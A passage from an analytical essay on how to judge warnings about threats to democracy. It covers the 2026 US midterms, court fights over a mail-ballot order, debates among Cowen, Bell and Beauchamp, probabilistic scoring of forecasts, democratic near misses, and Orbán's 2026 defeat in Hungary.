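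The misuse test applies in Saxony-Anhalt, where the interior ministry runs the intelligence office that classified the local AfD as extremist. An AfD minister will now be able to supervise that office and could direct it away from the party. Germans who support strong surveillance powers because they trust the present ministers should ask whether they would want Siegmund's ministers to have the same powers.

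The last test corresponds to the cost-loss rule with the probability of a real threat set to zero. The court amendment and the American act pass this test because clear rules also prevent ordinary disputes. Banning a harmless party would only do damage, so supporters of an AfD ban need to show a high probability that the party would end democracy and good reason to think a ban would prevent this. The public evidence so far is stronger on the party's contempt for equal rights than on either point.

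Loewenstein would answer that a determined enemy knows how to get around neutral, reversible rules. He has a point, since no rule about the number of judges will stop a party that wins two-thirds of both chambers. But the AfD is far from that, and applying to the Constitutional Court for a ban is less drastic than the ban itself, because six of the panel's eight judges would have to agree after a public examination of the evidence. Koch's *Parteiverbot und „politisches Ermessen“ am Beispiel der AfD* considers how much political discretion is left to the bodies that can apply. If they do apply, a narrower case against the most extreme state branches would deprive fewer voters of their party. So would an order cutting off state funding. The court imposed one on the National Democrats' successor in 2024 for six years, after which it lapses unless someone asks to renew it.

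## Judging a warning when the feared event has not happened

Many Americans spent 2026 preparing for a midterm election that they thought the Trump administration might rig or annul. The vote on November 3 went ahead normally, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Some commentators concluded that the warnings had been foolish, and others that heeding them had averted the danger. The result is consistent with both views, so choosing between them requires looking at what the administration tried, what stopped it, and how easily things could have gone differently.

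### What happened in the midterms

Before the vote, election experts feared that the administration would send federal agents to polling places, seize ballots or voting machines, and fight any results it disliked. *Voting Experts Feared "Chaos" on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026) reports that the administration never explicitly ruled out the agents or the seizures. It had already demanded unredacted voter rolls from the states. In the last days of the campaign, it threatened to prosecute officials who accepted ballots from people it had identified as likely noncitizens.

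Its most serious attempt concerned mail ballots, which about a third of American voters use. In March 2026, Trump signed an order telling the Postal Service to deliver election mail only to people the states had listed as eligible. Under the resulting plan, states had to adopt a uniform envelope and upload their lists to a new portal, and the Postal Service could refuse to deliver ballots for states that didn't comply. ABC News' *Supreme Court lifts a cloud over midterms* (2026) cites a whistleblower's warning that millions of ballots might never go out. Eight states vote almost entirely by mail and had few polling places to fall back on.

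Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued. A federal judge in Massachusetts held that the postal rule would violate federal law and the Constitution, which leave state and local officials to run most aspects of elections. The Supreme Court had sided with the administration in August, when it ruled that earlier blocks on Trump's order had come too soon. But on September 14, after mail voting had begun in some states, it left the Massachusetts judge's order in place. Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks efforts to stop mail voting this fall* (2026) reports that Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result, but only because officials had no time to apply the rule before November, a reason that would not protect mail voting in 2028.

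The mail ballot case was one of many. Klas (2026), in *Election interference didn't simply disappear on its own*, counts at least 34 federal court decisions that halted or blocked most of the administration's efforts to interfere.

*Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (Wang and Parks, 2026) found no major disruptions from the administration on Election Day. By the end of the night, no major Republican figure had disputed the results, according to *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized* (Huseman, 2026).

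Trump was less consistent. He had said a week earlier that he would respect the results "if they're honest elections," and on election night he seemed to accept them. On November 9, according to Schneid's *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results* (2026), he asked whether anybody really believed the election had been honest, and blamed voting machines and large "dumps" of early votes. AFP's *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the supposed irregularities.

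Trump's claim is also a warning about democracy and deserves the same test as the others. He cited polls that had been wrong and some very large batches of early votes. Polls miss in honest elections too, and election offices routinely report early votes in large batches, so neither fact is much more likely in a rigged election than in an honest one. Few prominent Republicans seem to have followed him. News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) describes an Arizona county official who told fellow Republicans the day after the vote that election denial had to stop.

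### False alarm, prevention or luck

A feared event may fail to happen because nobody was going to attempt it, because people stopped it, or because circumstances happened to be unfavorable. Different explanations can apply to different feared events in the same election. The plan for mail ballots was real and a court stopped it, but nobody has shown that there was a plan to annul the results.

A real threat also doesn't prove that the warnings about it were useful. The states sued over a signed presidential order, and they would probably have done so even if no political scientist had predicted a democratic breakdown. The warnings may have contributed more to local election officials' months of preparation, but Huseman reports that the officials don't know whether their preparations deterred anyone.

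| Evidence to look for | How it helps | What the midterms show |
|---|---|---|
| Orders or instructions to carry out the feared act | If a thorough search finds none, a false alarm is more likely | Clear for mail ballots and voter rolls; no sign of an order to annul results |
| The order of events | If the incumbent gave up only after opponents acted, prevention is more likely | Clear for mail ballots; unknown for federal agents at the polls |
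| Conduct after close results | If the incumbent accepts only heavy defeats, luck is more likely | Little evidence, because the national result was not close |
| Internal records of why officials dropped a plan | They can separate all three | Mostly not public |

The size of the Democratic victory makes luck hard to rule out. Suppose that before the vote there was a 30 percent chance of a close fight for control of Congress. Suppose also that the administration would have tried to overturn a close result 40 percent of the time and a clear one 5 percent of the time. The total risk of an attempt was then

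(0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.155

or about 16 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show what a landslide conceals. Once the result is clear, observers see only how the administration behaves when it has little to gain from a challenge. They learn almost nothing about what it would have done if 2,000 votes in one state had decided the Senate.

Better evidence may come later. From January 2027, the new Democratic majorities can subpoena officials and ask them what they planned and why they stopped. South Korean investigators were still finding signs of early preparation two years after Yoon's decree, so a verdict reached within days of an election should be tentative. Investigators from the opposing party will have their own reasons to find a plot, so documents from the time will be more valuable than recollections.

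### Was there ever a threat?

Without waiting for such evidence, Tyler Cowen wrote after the election that people who had predicted the end of American democracy "now look foolish," because democracy "never was under threat." His reasoning goes back to a 2018 essay in Politico, which argued that the American government is too large and unwieldy for anyone to seize. A would-be dictator would need to control the bureaucracy, the courts, Congress and semi-independent bodies such as the Federal Reserve, and could not control enough of them.

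Cowen made this argument in advance. In November 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *American democracy is very much alive, though not in all regards well*, he listed what had happened on a single day that month. An appeals court panel that included two Trump appointees rejected the president's defamation suit against CNN, a federal judge blocked the new Republican congressional map in Texas, and another judge dismissed the administration's challenge to a New York immigration law. These defeats matter to Cowen because nobody coordinated them. He thinks alarmed commentators pay too much attention to what bad people want and too little to how a large system behaves. He also blamed their error on dislike of Trump and a general bias toward pessimism. American political scientists expected about twice as many bad events as occurred, which supports his point about pessimism.

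But a list of one day's defeats can go out of date quickly. Within weeks the Supreme Court let Texas use the map. The journalist Beauchamp (2026), in *The new consensus about Trump and democracy is wrong*, reviews the 2018 essay and finds that much of what Cowen called impossible later happened. The Justice Department brought meritless cases against Trump's opponents. Nearly 20 percent of the federal workforce left in 18 months, including people who might have resisted. Congress let the White House withhold money that Congress had ordered the government to spend.

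Cowen's argument from size works best against the fear of a total dictatorship. A competitive authoritarian leader needs to control only part of the state, perhaps just prosecutors, the tax office and a broadcasting regulator. Trump's plan for mail ballots depended mainly on the Postal Service. Türkiye also had a large state, which did not protect it from competitive authoritarianism.

A better version of the argument relies on who runs elections instead of how big the government is. Bauer (2026), in *Why the Trump Election Interference Strategy Failed*, points out that the Constitution gives power over elections to the states, or to Congress if it chooses to set the rules. Thousands of local offices count the votes, and their staff don't work for the president. This division of power is a strong reason to doubt that a president can rig a national election, but it doesn't prevent misuse of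 the powers a president does have, such as directing federal prosecutors.

Some conservatives simply mocked the warnings. The Patriot Post's *On Those Dire 'Death of Democracy' Predictions* (2026), published by a partisan conservative site, ridiculed a New York Times article for its "deep sigh of relief" that the worst fears might have been overblown. Conservatives can make a more serious case by pointing out that a Supreme Court with six Republican appointees rejected the mail ballot plan, that Utah's Republican chief election officer told voters the election would proceed as normal, and that losing Republicans conceded around the country. People who had warned that the whole party would help Trump steal an election misjudged all of them. The attempt was still real, but many forecasters overestimated how much cooperation he would get.

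The historian David A. Bell gives a different reason for thinking that American democracy was safer than it looked. Fascism took hold in countries that the First World War had shattered, he writes in *Why Did History Not Repeat Itself?* (2026). Those countries had lost a huge proportion of their young men and gone through famine and economic collapse, and Germany and Italy had little experience of democracy. Nothing comparable has happened to Americans. Bell therefore thinks that there was never a genuinely fascist threat, and that the "guardrails," the laws and institutions that restrain a president, were "in surprisingly good shape to start with." He disagrees with liberals who credit their own efforts to reinforce the guardrails and progressives who credit left-wing populism.

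Bell has a good point about the guardrails. The judge who blocked the 2026 order on mail voting relied on the Constitution and existing federal law, so no new statute was needed. But legal protections still depend on people using them, because a court can block an order only if somebody sues, as 23 states did in this case. Bell also admits that in 2025 democracy "still seemed genuinely under threat."

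Bell's comparison with the 1920s and 1930s is less useful against warnings that never mentioned fascism. Hungary in 2010 was at peace, belonged to the European Union and had held free elections for twenty years. Its financial crisis was nothing like the aftermath of the First World War, yet Orbán still tilted the system heavily in his favor. Even if Bell's conditions are necessary for the rise of a leader like Hitler, a leader like Orbán may not need them.

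Baumann (2026), in *Conjunctive History & the Fascism Question*, complains that people in this debate conflate three questions: whether anything today resembles the fascism of that period, how such a thing would fare in twenty-first-century America, and whether the comparison is useful at all. Bell's strongest material concerns the second question. The writer John Ganz, whom Bell quotes, defends the comparison as useful because it had "a lot better track record predicting how Trump would behave" than its critics did. Both men could be right, since an analogy with fascism might be good at predicting what a leader will attempt without reliably predicting whether it will work.

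### An attempt that failed

In *Trump's authoritarianism caused the Democratic tsunami* (2026), Beauchamp argues that Trump made a real attempt at authoritarian rule and failed. He thinks it failed because courts, states and activists resisted each attempt to rig the election, and because power in the administration rested with one man whom subordinates dared not contradict. According to one reporter, staff had an informal rule that if Trump told them twice to do something, they did it at once. Beauchamp thinks this deference led to a war with Iran that raised prices and contributed to the Republicans' election defeat.

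Beauchamp had been making this argument since early 2025, before the vote, telling other worried observers that Trump wanted authoritarian power but was failing to weaken the opposition or make elections unfair. The court rulings are good evidence that resistance contributed to this failure. It is harder to show that incompetence did too, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and presidents with no authoritarian aims have also started unpopular wars. Beauchamp notes that Putin and Erdoğan rule in much the same personal way, but both have survived serious mistakes.

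If incompetence did matter, that was partly luck. Two days before the vote, *Democracy is not on the ballot, affordability is not the answer* (John Q, 2026) called the reasons for optimism "contingent and circumstantial." A bill that would have disenfranchised millions of voters had stalled in Congress. Trump was so unpopular that he would have lost even a rigged election, provided he kept up some pretense of competition. But voters had turned against him mostly over prices and war, and hardly anyone was talking about his attempt to overturn the 2020 election. On this view, a president with the same aims and a better economy would have been much more dangerous. Chávez, for example, had oil money when he consolidated power.

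Gurri answers Cowen with an analogy to Minneapolis, where people kept protesting in extreme cold after federal agents had killed two of them. Their persistence doesn't show that freedom of assembly was never under threat there. The analogy rebuts the claim that there was no threat at all, but it doesn't show how large the threat to the election was.

Turnout was also higher than some experts had feared. Ben Hovland, whom Trump had removed from a federal election commission, worried that the noise and confusion would make people "sit it out." *The 2026 US Midterms* (Kenworthy, 2026) puts turnout at an estimated 49 percent, which is very high for a midterm. So neither the administration's threats nor the warnings about them kept voters home in large numbers. They might still have discouraged some people and motivated more, and a national total can't separate the two effects.

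### Scoring three forecasts against a skeptic

How much a quiet election should lower anyone's opinion of the people who issued the warnings depends mainly on the probability they gave. Suppose a skeptic gives the feared event a 1 percent chance of happening by a certain date, and three other forecasters give it 20, 45 and 95 percent. The 20 percent is Gurri's estimate of the risk to democracy. The 45 percent is the median political scientist's estimate, in Bright Line Watch's 2024 survey, of the chance that Trump would try to stay in power past January 2029. The 95 percent stands for people who called a catastrophe practically inevitable.

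These real forecasts covered different events and deadlines, and the one about 2029 is still open. For the sake of the example, assume that they all covered the same event and that the deadline has passed without it. An observer starts with even odds between the skeptic and the forecaster who said 20 percent. The skeptic had given the actual outcome a 99 percent chance and the forecaster had given it 80 percent, so the chance that the skeptic had the right probability is now

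0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55 percent

The last column of the table assumes that the same test is repeated, with independent results, and that the event never happens.

| Forecast | Squared error | Chance that the skeptic was right, after one non-event | Non-events needed to reach about 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 55% | 14 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 64% | 5 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 1 |

One quiet election barely distinguishes a 1 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Cowen may be right that the danger was negligible, but an observer who thought the two estimates equally likely before the midterms would be only 55 percent confident in the lower one afterward. If the feared event had happened, that confidence would have fallen to about 5 percent, so a single case can count much more heavily against a skeptic than against a moderate alarmist.

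Repeated false alarms count against even moderate warnings. Someone who announces a 20 percent risk of collapse before every election should have lost nearly all credibility by the fourteenth if collapse never follows. Few people track their own warnings for that long, so there is good reason for someone else to record them.

A claim that an event is inevitable loses credibility when the event does not happen. The best-known example is from a 2017 interview, in which Timothy Snyder called it "pretty much inevitable" that Trump would follow Hitler's example. According to Bell's summary, Snyder expected Trump to declare a state of emergency soon and stage a coup. No such emergency occurred from 2017 through 2019. A forecaster who gives a 95 percent probability and is wrong immediately loses the argument to the skeptic.

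In fairness to Snyder, he predicted in the interview that Trump would try, and he expected the attempt to fail. Trump did try to overturn an election, more than three years later and by other means, so the prediction holds up far better as a forecast of an attempt at some point than as a forecast of an imminent coup. But many readers will have taken "inevitable" to mean that democracy was finished, and a writer who uses the word about politics should expect that. Snyder also had little to gain by using it. If he had said that an attempt was likely and would probably fail, his practical advice would have been the same and he would now look prescient.

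Even when the feared event does not happen, other events can show whether a forecaster's reasoning was right. One skeptic might have given a 1 percent chance because they thought Trump would never attempt anything, while another gave the same 1 percent because they expected him to try and the courts to stop him. Both get the same score for the midterms, but the first was wrong about the attempt. Only the second understood what was happening, so their next forecast deserves more trust.

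### Near misses and relapses

In a 2018 article, Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq defined a democratic "near miss" as a case in which a working democracy deteriorates without becoming fully authoritarian, then at least partly recovers within a few years. Their examples were Finland in the early 1930s, Colombia in 2010 and Sri Lanka in 2015.

In each of the three near misses, people who could have gone along refused. Finland's conservative president, who owed his office partly to the Lapua movement, turned against it when it rebelled. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Uribe's third term. In Sri Lanka, Mahinda Rajapaksa lost the presidential election of January 2015, and senior officials reportedly refused to help him stay in office. The American case looks similar, with judges and Republican election officials playing the decisive roles. Turkish judges also resisted, but they lost their posts.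 Countries like Turkey, where refusal failed, are by definition not near misses, so three successes can't show that refusal usually works.

Finland has been a democracy ever since, but in Sri Lanka the president who had beaten Rajapaksa tried to install him as prime minister in 2018. The courts intervened, and Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency a year later.

Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar of authoritarian governments, fears that the United States will follow the Sri Lankan pattern. After the midterms, she warned that countries that slide into authoritarian rule relapse after their first recovery. Raw Story's *Expert shares disturbing warning about GOP's midterm wipeout* (2026) quotes her in its headline as saying "Everybody falls back." The strongest evidence for her view is that after voters removed Trump in 2020, many people concluded that the danger had passed, and he returned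 four years later with more loyal subordinates.

Scheppele's "everybody" is too strong. Finland didn't fall back, though she could reply that it had never become authoritarian. Other recoveries, such as Brazil's and Poland's, are too recent to count either way. Her claim is better understood as a warning that one election victory is weak evidence of safety. Several people who are more optimistic about the midterms share that view. Brechenmacher (2026), in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, argues that electoral accountability works but that the hard task of repairing American democracy remains. Beauchamp calls Trump a "caged authoritarian" who will probably try to break out, and expects a different kind of threat in 2027. An early sign of such a threat came around the election, when Trump ordered a Justice Department investigation over threats to impeach him, according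 to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates*.

Optimists can be overconfident too. In *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, McFaul (2026) wrote the day after the vote that the Democratic victory "ensures" that any further attempt by Trump to undermine democratic institutions in the next two years will fail. A hostile Congress can hold hearings, withhold funding and, in the Senate, reject appointees. It can't easily stop a president from issuing pardons or directing prosecutors, and it needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. McFaul's forecast is as absolute as the claims of inevitability, and one successful attempt would refute it.

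People also tend to mistake a narrow escape for a success. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the mission had escaped disaster only by chance as when nothing had gone wrong. Citizens may make the same mistake about an election that a court rescued seven weeks before the vote, and relax the precautions that helped.

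### Could an autocrat lose an election?

Hungary's April 2026 election is a harder case. Researchers had classified Orbán's government as competitive authoritarian for years, but he lost heavily and left office. The fact that voters could remove him raises the question of whether he was ever an autocrat.

By Levitsky and Way's definition, Orbán could have been a competitive authoritarian even if he lost an election, since such incumbents sometimes lose. What matters is how much support the opposition needed to win. In 2014, Orbán's party took two-thirds of the seats in parliament with about 45 percent of the vote. In 2022, international observers reported that the campaign lacked a level playing field. Suppose these advantages meant that an opposition needed 54 percent of the vote to win. It would lose with 52 percent, which would have been enough in a fair contest, and win with 58 percent.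 Someone who saw only the election it won might think the system had been fair all along.

John Q attributes the defeat partly to aerial photographs of Orbán's country estate, which had two swimming pools. Voters could see and resent corruption, whatever they thought about the Constitutional Court. An opposition that needs a scandal, a weak economy and a unified ticket to win an election is not competing on equal terms, but a country where it can win that way is plainly not a dictatorship.

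Orbán's defeat still disproves the warnings that he could never lose or would never leave. Skeptics can also fairly complain that if the label "competitive authoritarian" fits a government whether it wins or loses, no election result can refute it. Those who use the label then have to name other evidence that could, such as fair broadcasting or even-handed prosecutors.

The same test should apply to Levitsky and Way's verdict on the United States, published a month before the midterms. The Democratic victory doesn't refute it, since they had said the opposition could win. The way the election was run counts more against it. Bauer, who had been following the administration's attempts to intervene, called the midterms "a free and fair election conducted under law," and unfair elections are a large part of what their label means. The prosecutions of Trump's opponents and the pressure on broadcasters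 are still evidence for the verdict.
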